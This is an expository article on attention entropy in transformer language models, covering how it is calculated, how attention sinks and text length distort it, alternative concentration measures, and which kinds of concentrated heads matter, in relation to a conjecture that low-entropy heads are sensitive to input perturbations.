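# Attention entropy and the sensitivity of transformer attention heads to changes in their input

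## Attention heads, concentration and the question of fragility

Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head spreads its weight over a text. Attention heads are components of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, and they carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads draw almost everything from a single word or word fragment, while others average over many. Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of a head's weights, so it is low when most of the weight sits in one place and highest when the weight is even. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Entropy Meets Importance* that heads with low entropy may also be more fragile, meaning more easily upset by altered or unfamiliar input. The suggestion is plausible but rather imprecise, because "altered" and "upset" can each mean several things.

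### What one head computes

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, builds a head from three learned linear maps that turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, and divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector. This gives a logit for each pair of tokens. In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask removes all later tokens, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

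The softmax function then turns the logits s₁, …, sₙ into weights pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). The weights are positive, sum to one, and form the attention row of the querying token. The head's result for that token is the weighted sum of the values, p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ.

This example uses the four tokens "The dog chased it" and the attention row for "it". The logits and values below are invented, and each value is a single number to keep the sum short (in the original model, it was a 64-dimensional vector).

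| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 2.72 | 0.046 | 2 | 0.1 |
| dog | 4 | 54.60 | 0.920 | 10 | 9.2 |
| chased | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 | −4 | −0.1 |
| it | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | | 59.32 | 1.000 | | 9.2 |

Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a logit three higher than the next highest is enough to give "dog" a weight of 0.92. Dividing every logit by four keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the weights to 0.21, 0.45, 0.17 and 0.17, and the output falls from 9.2 to 4.3.

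A layer contains many heads running in parallel, eight in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by an output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own matrix and adding the products. The sum goes into the residual stream, a running total for each token that every layer adds to and every later layer reads from. The model computes its prediction from the final total, which combines each head's contribution with many others.

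### Concentrated heads, diffuse heads and attention sinks

A concentrated head's rows typically look like the one in the table, with most of the weight on a few tokens. A diffuse head's rows look more like the flattened version. These labels describe averages over many rows and texts, and individual rows can differ considerably from the average.

It can also hide which tokens receive the weight. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that language models put a surprisingly large share of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. When they limited Llama-2-13B to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line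 breaks gave 5.60, so position mattered far more than meaning. They named these initial tokens attention sinks. Their explanation is that the weights in a row must sum to one, so a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant, and every later token can attend to the first.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 200 studies, defines a sink more strictly, as a token that draws exceptionally high attention and also carries little information. A noun that draws 92% of a row's attention because the sentence is about it is therefore not a sink. Sinks are still very common. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B fell on the marker that opens the text.

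Even a large weight on a sink usually adds little to the head's output, because it multiplies a small value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are significantly smaller than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends very sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Of the tokens they plot, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the opening marker has the smallest. The attention entropy is low in both cases, but the head contributes much to the output only when it attends to the apostrophe.

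### Kinds of change to the input

The mildest perturbation is small continuous noise added to the token vectors. Nobody can type such a change, but it suits mathematical analysis, since calculus gives the response to a small enough nudge. Changes to text come in jumps. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compare six of them:

- random substitution of characters
- typos, in which a neighbouring key on the keyboard replaces the right one
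- random substitution of tokens
- random substitution of whole words
- substitution of synonyms
- shuffling of the tokens inside a stretch of text

Random token substitution and shuffling keep the number of tokens fixed. The other four changes can alter how the text splits into tokens, and a single wrong letter may turn one familiar token into three unfamiliar ones. The attention row then has a different length, and its fifth entry may no longer correspond to the fifth entry of the clean row. Chan and colleagues therefore transplanted clean head outputs into damaged runs only for the two changes that preserve token count. Deleting words or inserting irrelevant sentences causes the same problem.

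With 5% of characters replaced, the small model GPT-2 wrote continuations whose normalised edit distance from the originals was 0.54, against 0.18 with 5% of tokens replaced. The two conditions are not equally severe, because a 5% chance of replacement per character gives a five-letter word a 23% chance of containing an error.

A model that withstands random edits to its input fairly well can still be vulnerable to adversarial edits, which are chosen because they do harm. Chan and colleagues use a version of HotFlip, a method that picks positions at random, uses the model's gradients to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each, and keeps the one that most increases the model's prediction error. GPT-2's error, measured as negative log-likelihood, was 3.9 on clean text. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, it rose to 8.5 for random replacements and 11.0 for adversarial ones at the same positions.

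Distribution shift can occur without any edit to the input. When a model trained on news reports processes hospital notes, the vocabulary, the sentence forms and the cues that predict the answer all differ from those in training, even if every word is spelled correctly. The new text usually has no clean counterpart, so researchers have to compare a head's average behaviour on the two collections.

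### Three meanings of "sensitive"

Calling a head sensitive can mean that its attention weights change, that its output changes, or that the model's answer changes. Elhage and colleagues explain why the weights and the output can change independently. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head draws on, while separate matrices determine what it copies from them. If "The" and "dog" in the table both had the value 10, weight could move from one to the other without changing the output. Conversely, if "dog" were replaced by "cat", with the same key but a value of −6, the row of attention weights would stay the same while the output dropped from 9.2 to −5.5.

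Whether a change in one head changes the model's answer depends on the rest of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer at a time and found that another layer would compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends this to single heads in Pythia-1B, where later components partly make up for the loss of many late-layer heads. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) disabled four, six or all eight heads of a layer in a small attention-only model that continues number sequences. The model still recovered from damaged input about as often as before. This result is an average over layers, so it could hide one layer that matters a great deal.

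This redundancy is not universal. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) switched off a random selection of about 15% of the heads in one layer, repeated this forty times, and compared the predictions. Some confident predictions stayed the same every time, while others that were initially just as confident changed because they depended on one path. This fragility helped to predict errors when the model had to answer from a supplied passage. For trivia questions answered from memory, it predicted errors no better than the model's confidence did, which fits the view that much knowledge is stored outside the attention heads. An answer can therefore also change while a given head barely changes, because the damage passed through other parts of the model.

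A head's entropy alone does not show whether the model's answer depends on that head. TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two heads in its first layer that both had a normalised entropy of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a multiplication task. Removing one had a large effect at that layer, but removing the other did not. *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* (2024), however, reports that when altered tables changed the attention entropy of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the size of the change correlated with the loss of accuracy, most strongly in the middle layers. This correlation concerns changes in entropy, so it does not show whether heads that start with low entropy are affected more.

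Different measures of how much a model's output changes can disagree. Chan and colleagues found that replacing 30% of tokens altered GPT-2's continuations about as much as replacing 30% of words (0.58 and 0.57), but the prediction error was higher for tokens (8.6 against 7.4).

### The conjecture

In October 2025 Choi and colleagues wrote that low-entropy heads "may correlate with increased sensitivity to input perturbations", and that this would lead to unstable predictions under distribution shift. They wrote this to motivate a pruning method, which removes heads to reduce the computation a model needs. They drew on earlier work by Zhai and colleagues, in which persistently low entropy accompanied unstable training. Their own hypothesis is that, within a trained model, the more concentrated heads should react more strongly when the input changes. They do not specify which perturbations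 they mean or at which level the sensitivity should appear, although the mention of predictions suggests the model's output. Their main experiments measure stability by agreement with the unpruned model and do not perturb the inputs, so they do not test the hypothesis directly.

The intuition that concentrated heads are fragile comes from their reliance on one token. If a typo or substitution changes that token, the other tokens do little to dilute the effect. In the example, swapping "dog" for "cat" moved the concentrated head's output by 14.7 and the flattened version's by only 7.2.

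The counterargument is that a large lead is hard to overturn. If an edit elsewhere in the sentence raises the logit of "chased" by one point, the weight on "dog" falls from 0.92 to 0.89 in the concentrated row and from 0.45 to 0.35 in the diffuse row, about four times as far. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division by √d because they suspected that large dot products push softmax into regions with "extremely small gradients". Such gradients are bad for learning, but they also mean that small changes in the logits barely change the attention weights.

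The two arguments are compatible, since one concerns damage to the selected token and the other concerns competition from the remaining tokens. The second also assumes that the same edit shifts the logits equally in both heads, but whatever makes a head's logits large may magnify the edit as well. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this possibility. It reports that small changes to the input altered the next token much more often after softmax in decoder-only language models was replaced with ssmax, a variant that amplifies differences between logits according to the length of the text. However, the replacement affects every attention layer at once, so the result cannot show that the concentrated heads within an ordinary model are the sensitive ones.

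Barbero and colleagues, by contrast, found a case in which concentrated attention made a model less sensitive to a change in its input. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B and followed the effect through the layers, with and without the opening marker. Without the marker, the attention patterns were much smoother and the change disturbed the other tokens' representations far more. Concentration was protective because the weight rested on the marker, which the edit had not touched. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of concentration, since removing the marker also removes the model's usual sink.

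## What attention entropy measures and how it is computed

Attention entropy reduces an attention row to one number. For a row with weights p₁, …, pₙ, it is

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ),

where a weight of zero adds nothing. If someone drew a token at random in proportion to the weights, H would measure the uncertainty about which token came up. It is 0 when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n tokens have the same weight.

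Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Some papers use base-two logarithms, which give bits, and one nat is 1.44 bits. *EMAformer* (2025), a paper on time-series forecasting, gives the maximum entropy for seven items as 2.81 bits, which is 1.95 nats. Raw entropies from two papers are comparable only if the units match.

Exponentiating the entropy makes it easier to interpret. A row that divides its weight evenly among k tokens has an entropy of ln k, so exp(H) equals k. For an uneven row, exp(H) is the effective number of tokens, which is how many evenly weighted tokens would give the same entropy. In the earlier example, the row for "it" in "The dog chased it" has an entropy of 0.36 nats, or 1.4 effective tokens. The flattened version has 1.29 nats, or 3.6 effective tokens out of a possible four.

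### From one row to a whole head

A head produces one row for every token in every text, so a single figure for the head has to be an average. Chan and colleagues compute it for GPT-2 in three steps:

1. Take the entropy of each row.
2. Divide it by the logarithm of the number of tokens visible from that position, which gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.
3. Average over the rows of a text, and then over texts.

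Each row's entropy has to be divided by its maximum before the rows are averaged, because the maximum differs between rows. In GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the maximum entropy is 2.3 nats for the tenth token and 4.6 for the hundredth. Chan and colleagues leave out the first row, where the first token can attend only to itself. The entropy and its maximum are both zero in that row, so the ratio is undefined.

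In a model without a mask, all rows have the same length, so entropy can be normalised with one division at the end. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* uses this method. Normalising was necessary because the model had 4 tokens to attend to on one dataset and 35 on the other, so the maximum raw entropy differed by a factor of 2.6.

The entropy of each row must also be computed before averaging. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the second token in one text and all of it on the fifth token in another. Both rows have an entropy of 0, but averaging them first gives a row with 0.5 on each of two tokens and an entropy of 0.69. This wrongly suggests that the head divides its attention within each text. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* warns against this mistake and explains that it always errs in the same direction. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy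 of the average row is at least as large as the average of the row entropies. The gap between the two is also informative, since it grows with the differences between the rows.

Averaging over heads has the same effect. EMAformer's entropy comparison averages the attention matrices of all heads before taking the entropy of each row. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same within one layer of a language model. If four heads each put all their weight on a different token, the averaged row has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. High entropy in the averaged matrix can therefore come from diffuse heads or from concentrated heads that attend to different places, so it cannot be used to test a claim about individual heads.

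Even when a head's average entropy is computed correctly, it may not describe any of the head's rows. If half the rows have one effective token and the other half have a hundred, the average entropy is 2.3, which corresponds to ten effective tokens. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots entropy against the position of the querying token and distinguishes "rigid" heads, whose entropy hardly changes between queries, from "dynamic" heads, whose entropy does change. A dynamic head may be concentrated on exactly those words where an input change matters, but its average entropy would not show this.

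The entropy calculation can also fail numerically. As a weight p approaches zero, p ln p approaches zero too, but if the computer rounds the weight down to zero, it multiplies zero by minus infinity, which is undefined. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), which proposes an alternative to entropy for choosing which heads to prune, notes that long texts cause such failures because they produce many tiny weights. A common remedy is to add a small constant, such as 10⁻¹², inside the logarithm.

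### The effect of text length

Normalising removes the growth of the maximum, but a head's score still depends on length. A row spread evenly over ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3 in any text, but its normalised entropy is 0.77 when 20 tokens are visible and 0.33 when 1,000 are. The head draws on ten tokens in both cases, so it is more concentrated in the longer text only if concentration is measured as a share of the text rather than as a number of tokens.

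Softmax pushes the other way. It gives every token some weight, so a longer text adds competitors even if none of them is relevant. Suppose the row for "it" gained more and more tokens with a logit of 0:

| Visible tokens | Weight on "dog" | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 3.62 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 6.75 | 0.98 |

The logit of "dog" is still 4 and still leads by three points. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that if the logits stay within fixed bounds, normalised entropy under softmax tends to 1 as the text grows. To stay concentrated, a head must widen its margin as the text gets longer. The same paper studies α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. If only k tokens have nonzero weight, the entropy cannot exceed ln k, however long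 the text becomes.

The simplest safeguard is to compare heads or models on texts of equal length. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) measures entropy separately at several evaluation lengths, starting at 512 tokens. Models trained on longer sequences had lower entropy at every evaluation length, so a difference in evaluation length cannot explain the result.

Li and colleagues test two further variants in a study of which tokens in a model's written reasoning are most useful for training. Top-k entropy keeps only the k largest weights in a row, rescales them to sum to one and takes their entropy. Fixed-position entropy does the same with the first 256 visible positions. Both give all sufficiently long rows the same maximum, but top-k entropy discards the long tail of small weights, and fixed-position entropy discards everything after the cut-off, including, for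 most of a long text, the neighbouring words that many heads attend to.

In Li and colleagues' results, the relationship between entropy and attention distance depended on how entropy was defined. They compared the fifth of tokens with the lowest entropy and the fifth with the highest. By normalised entropy, the low-entropy tokens attended slightly farther back in the text, but by raw entropy, the high-entropy tokens attended much farther back. Raw entropy tends to be higher late in a text, where there are also more earlier tokens to attend to, and the gap shrank when they used only the first 512 tokens of each response. Under every definition, fewer positions accounted for a given share of the attention from low-entropy tokens. This supports the use of entropy as a measure of how concentrated attention is, although the finding is close to what the word "concentrated" means.

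### The effect of the first token

Whether the calculation includes the attention sink matters even more. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured average attention entropy in three LLaMA models on educational web pages. In LLaMA-8B, it was 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 when they excluded that token and took the entropy of the remaining weights. In effective tokens, that is a rise from 3.4 to 13.6, so the same heads look sharply focused or fairly spread out depending on whether the first token is included.

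A short formula explains why. Let a be the weight on the first token and R the entropy of the other weights after rescaling. The entropy of the whole row is then

H = h(a) + (1 − a)R, where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

The term h(a) is at most 0.69, and the factor 1 − a shrinks the contribution of the other tokens. In LLaMA-8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average. A row with that weight on its first token and an entropy of 2.61 among the rest would have a total entropy of 1.37, which is close to the measured 1.21. The two values should not be expected to match exactly, because the calculation uses averages.

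A row that gives 99% of its weight to the sink and spreads the last 1% evenly over a thousand tokens has an entropy of only 0.13. A row that gives 99% to the one name needed to answer a question can have the same entropy. This is a problem for *Page-EntroKV* (2026), a method for deciding which parts of a long text a model should keep in memory, because it tries to favour heads that retrieve specific information. *Page-EntroKV* shows that changing the entropy formula does not help, because any version based on the full row gives both heads a low score. Their scores differ only after the sink is removed. A ranking by raw entropy therefore mixes heads that attend mostly to a sink with heads that select a meaningful word, and there is no obvious reason why both kinds should be equally sensitive to changes in the input.

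Removing the sink can make a head look perfectly concentrated when it adds almost nothing to the model. For example, if 99% of the weight is on the sink and the remaining 1% is on one other token, the entropy without the sink is 0. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) offers a way to track this. Since the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is roughly the weighted average of the other tokens' values multiplied by 1 − a, where a is the sink's weight. Reporting 1 − a next to the entropy of the remaining weights distinguishes a head that is selecting tokens from one whose output is close to zero.

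### Two rows with the same entropy

Rows without a sink can also have nearly the same entropy while distributing attention very differently. For example, suppose a text has 41 visible tokens. Row A gives 0.5 to each of two tokens and almost nothing to the rest. Row B gives 0.9 to one token and 0.0025 to each of the other forty.

| Measure | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
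| Effective number of tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Largest weight | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Tokens needed to reach 75% of the weight | 2 | 1 |
| Tokens needed to reach 95% of the weight | 2 | 21 |
| Entropy of the two largest weights, rescaled | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Entropy after removing one of the heaviest tokens | 0.00 | 3.69 |

The rows' entropies agree to within a thousandth of a nat. In row B, the forty small weights add up to only a tenth of the total, but they supply 0.60 of the 0.69 nats because each has a large negative logarithm. Most of row B's entropy therefore comes from tokens that have little effect on the output. The rows also respond very differently when the input changes.

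Row B is more concentrated by both the largest weight and the sum of squared weights. The sum of squares is 1/n when the weight is spread evenly over n tokens and 1 when it is all on one token, and it never exceeds the largest weight. Physicists call it the inverse participation ratio. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) uses it to measure how localised attention is, and *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) uses it to detect attention that has collapsed onto a few tokens.

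These measures all belong to the Rényi family, which defines entropy as ln(Σ pⱼ^α) / (1 − α) for any positive order α other than 1. *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (2026) explains that orders above 1 emphasise the larger weights, while an order approaching 1 gives Shannon's formula. At order 2, the entropy is the negative logarithm of the sum of the squared weights. As the order approaches infinity, the entropy depends only on the largest weight. Row A's entropy is 0.69 at every order, but row B's falls from 0.69 under Shannon's formula to 0.21 at order 2 and 0.11 at the infinite limit. Shannon entropy balances a row's peak against its tail, so it can give the same value to rows as different as A and B.

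Counting the tokens needed to reach a given share of the weight avoids logarithms, but the count depends on the share chosen. Row B needs fewer tokens than row A to reach 75% but ten times as many to reach 95%. These disagreements may average out on real text. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) measured the percentage of attention scores a model must keep to reach 95% of its normal performance. Across task categories, that percentage correlated with average attention entropy at 0.85. This supports entropy as a rough guide to how many tokens a task requires. The evidence is weaker for single heads, because each point in the correlation is an average over a whole category.

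### Weighting tokens by what they contribute

All the measures so far use only the attention weights, but a token's effect on the output also depends on its value vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiply each value vector by the head's output matrix and compare the result with the output of the whole layer. They define a token's contribution as the product of three factors: its attention weight, the length of this transformed value vector divided by the length of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. The contributions sum to one over all tokens and heads, but a contribution is negative when the angle is greater than 90 degrees. To compute an entropy, they take absolute values and rescale each row to sum to one.

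They compared this entropy with that of the plain weights and that of "value-weighted" attention, which includes the length of the value vector but not its direction. The results for LLaMA-8B were:

| Entropy of | With first token | Without first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.21 | 2.61 |
| Value-weighted attention | 2.30 | 2.58 |
| Contributions | 1.79 | 2.27 |

The attention weights are the most concentrated of the three when the first token is included and the least concentrated when it is excluded. The order changes the same way in the two smaller models, LLaMA-1B and LLaMA-3B.

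The first column mostly reflects the small value vector of the sink, which is the first token. This token received 70.8% of the attention in LLaMA-8B but only 15.9% of the value-weighted attention and 14.2% of the contribution, so including values spreads the row out. Among the other tokens, the length of the value vectors barely changes the entropy. Accounting for their direction lowers it from 13.2 effective tokens to 9.7, because some tokens receive attention but have values that do not point along the output. Attention entropy therefore makes LLaMA-8B's heads look too concentrated when the sink is included and slightly too spread out when it is excluded.

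Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested whether contributions identify the tokens that matter. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest or lowest to zero, and recorded the change in prediction error. On maths word problems, contribution was the best guide in all four models they tested, and plain attention was the worst. They excluded the sinks from removal in this comparison. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute this to a flaw in the attention-based ranking. But it also shows that a token with a small measured contribution can be indispensable, so contribution does not fully measure importance either.

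In LLaMA-8B, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution among tokens other than the first, and weight and direction together explained 83%. Some of this agreement is automatic, since the weight is a factor in the contribution. For the first token, the weight explained only 8%.

### What a single number leaves out

Reordering the attention weights in a row does not change its entropy. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses this property. A model that puts all its attention on one position has an entropy near zero wherever that position is, so entropy can reveal a sink that has moved away from the first token. The same property is a drawback for measuring robustness, because an edit that moves all of a head's attention from the right word to a wrong one leaves its entropy at zero.

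For the same reason, entropy does not measure how far a token is from the tokens it attends to. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, study models that treat the square patches of an image as tokens. They exclude a special classification token, which has no position in the image, and compute normalised entropy over the 64 patches. They also report the mean attention distance, which is the attention-weighted average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. A corner patch that attends only to itself and one that attends only to the opposite corner both have an entropy of 0, but their distances are 0 and 1.

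Attention entropy also does not measure the model's confidence in its next word, which is reflected in a separate entropy taken over the vocabulary. Li and colleagues compared the two on 97,995 tokens and found a correlation of −0.19. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" often appeared where next-word entropy was high but attention entropy was low. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) uses "attention entropy" for a different quantity, the entropy of a single set of importance scores for the whole sequence. A head that always attends only to the previous token would have row entropies of zero, but if importance meant the total attention each token receives, its importance scores would be almost even and their entropy would be near its maximum.

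Finally, a head can have low entropy whether the position it attends to is fixed or depends entirely on the text. A head that always attends to the first token and a head that always attends to the subject of the sentence can have the same entropy in every row. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) therefore records the variance of attention patterns across inputs separately. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) instead collects a head's outputs over a batch of texts and uses the exponential of an entropy to count the directions in which they vary. A head whose output points the same way for every text scores close to 1, however its attention weights are distributed.

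## What concentrated heads do

A concentrated head may select tokens by position or by content, or it may put most of its weight on an attention sink and have little effect. Researchers distinguish these cases by checking which tokens receive the weight, and several of the categories they use come from two 2019 studies.

### Early findings in BERT and translation models

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured the average entropy of all 144 heads in BERT, an early Google language model that reads a whole passage at once. They used 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Some heads, especially in the lower layers and most of all in the first, had very broad attention. They typically gave no word more than 10% of the weight, which implies an entropy of at least 2.3 nats, or ten effective tokens. Among the concentrated heads, four gave more than half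 their weight to the previous token on average, and five gave more than half to the next one.

Other heads attended to grammatically related words. Clark and colleagues treated the word that a head attended to most as its prediction of a grammatical partner. One head in the eighth layer correctly predicted the verb for a direct object 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best rule based on a fixed distance. Another head linked words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a fixed distance. No single head captured grammar as a whole, since the best one identified only 34.5% of all links, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

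BERT's input contained two separator tokens, one at the end of each paragraph. In layers 6 to 10, they received over half of all attention, although an even spread would have given them about 1/64. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to a separator when their function does not apply. In the head that linked objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the weight on separators also had little effect on BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues doubted that the separators were collecting information about the passage for other heads to use, because the separators gave over 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other.

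Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the 48 heads that read the source sentence in models translating from English. They estimated how much each head contributed to the translation and found three functions among the most important ones:

- **Positional heads** put their largest weight on the same relative position, in practice the word before or after, at least 90% of the time.
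- **Syntactic heads** find a grammatically related word, such as a verb's subject, at least 10% more accurately than the best fixed position does.
- **Rare-word heads** attend to the least frequent words in the sentence.

Voita and colleagues also measured a head's "confidence", the average of the largest weight in each row. It was above 0.8 for every positional head, and confident heads were mostly important ones. The rare-word head was the clear exception, because it was the most important head in the first layer but had low confidence. In a model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a fairly uncommon word. It had a specific function but was not concentrated, so a search for low-entropy heads would miss it.

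Voita and colleagues tested which heads their models needed by giving each head a learned on-off switch and penalising the model for every head left on. An English–Russian model with 10 of its 48 heads left on lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be switched off. When few heads were left, some positional heads also began to track grammar, so a head's function can change with further training.

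### Scores for positional and matching heads

Later studies of language models often identify a head by averaging its attention weights on the tokens it should attend to if it has its supposed function. Chan and colleagues use three such scores for GPT-2. In the definitions below, α(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j. The previous-token score uses ordinary text. The other two use a sequence of L random tokens repeated once, to remove clues from meaning and grammar.

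| Score | Average of | Taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | α(i, i − 1) | every token after the first |
| Duplicate-token | α(i, i − L) | the second copy |
| Induction | α(i, i − L + 1) | the second copy, except its last token |

In the sequence "cup road lamp fish cup road lamp fish", where L is 4, a previous-token head at the second "road" attends to the second "cup", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "road", and an induction head attends to the first "lamp". Copying "lamp" gives the right prediction because "lamp" also follows the second "road".

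An induction head continues patterns by attending to B when A appears again, if B followed A earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked the emergence of these heads during training to a sudden gain in models' ability to learn from earlier text. Elhage and colleagues had already described the mechanism in a two-layer model. A previous-token head in the first layer selects by position and copies each token's identity into the next position. The induction head in the second layer uses these copies to select by content, matching its query to the position that carries the current token's identity.

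*Spectral Probe-Circuits* tested whether induction heads matter in a model with 124 million parameters. The model completed random patterns correctly 16.1% of the time, and removing any one of three induction heads reduced this by 5 to 10 percentage points. Removing any one of three previous-token heads reduced it by at most one point.

The same paper sorts heads by selectivity, the ratio of the weight on a target position to the weight it would get if attention were spread evenly. A head needs a ratio of 30 to enter a category, which in a text of 256 tokens is a weight of about 0.12. If the head spread the rest of its weight evenly, its normalised entropy would be 0.95. A head can therefore favour a position enough to be categorised without being concentrated.

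### Heads that retrieve a fact

A retrieval head attends from a question to the place in the text that holds the answer. A researcher can find one by planting a fact in a text, asking about it later and measuring the attention weight on the planted words. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* did this with a model of 51 million parameters trained on simple stories. Some texts contained a sentence giving a secret code word, followed by other text and a question about the code.

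Removing four heads from the first layer reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer left it at 85%. However, when the model had to produce the code word, the four important heads put only 14% to 27% of their attention weight on it, which was still 42 to 95 times the weight on a typical other token.

These figures are averages over 200 examples, so some rows may have been much sharper. The model was also tiny, and the questions came only 5 to 30 tokens after the code word. Retrieval heads in large models may be more concentrated. Even so, a head can be essential to retrieving a fact without putting most of its weight on that fact.

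Induction heads are scored on artificial text full of repetition, but in ordinary text there is often no earlier match to attend to. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* suggests that some heads in Pythia 1B act as both induction heads and first-token heads. If such a head is labelled only by its strongest pattern, the first-token behaviour can hide the induction behaviour. The head's low entropy on ordinary text may come mainly from rows in which it attends to the first token and copies nothing.

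### Heads parked on a sink

In large models, many concentrated heads attend mainly to the first token. Barbero and colleagues found that the average weight on the opening marker was above 0.8 in 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. A head with that much weight on one token has a normalised entropy of at most 0.27 in a text of 1,000 tokens, however it spreads the rest. The lowest layers are an exception. Xiao and colleagues found that the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave the first token over half its attention, except in the bottom two layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model it tested.

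Such a head may do almost nothing, because the sink's value vector is small. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its weight to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and the rest to tokens whose value vectors have length 1. Its output has length at most 0.145. If the head gave the 0.95 to one of the other tokens instead, its output would have length at least 0.9. The head's rows are equally concentrated in both cases, but in the first it is effectively switched off. Other tokens, including punctuation marks, can play the same role as the sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* recommends looking for tokens that combine a high attention weight with a small value vector.

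Experiments that remove heads mostly support this explanation. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing a head with a high average weight on the opening marker consistently had little effect. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) switched off many heads at once, choosing them separately for each input. Across 14 models, it could switch off more than 12% of heads on average while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. Other heads might have compensated for the loss of one head in the first study, but this cannot easily explain the results of the second.

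Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared twelve ways of finding idle heads, including low average entropy. The best measure was the average size of a head's output relative to the outputs of other heads in its layer, which ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. Looking only at the weight on the first token missed more than 7% of idle heads. A head can also be idle without a single sink if it spreads its weight over several tokens that all have small value vectors.

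These results seem to conflict with Voita and colleagues' finding that confident heads were important. However, they left the end-of-sentence symbol out of their confidence measure because it is not a real word. This probably excluded the main sink, so a head that attended mostly to that symbol would not have counted as confident.

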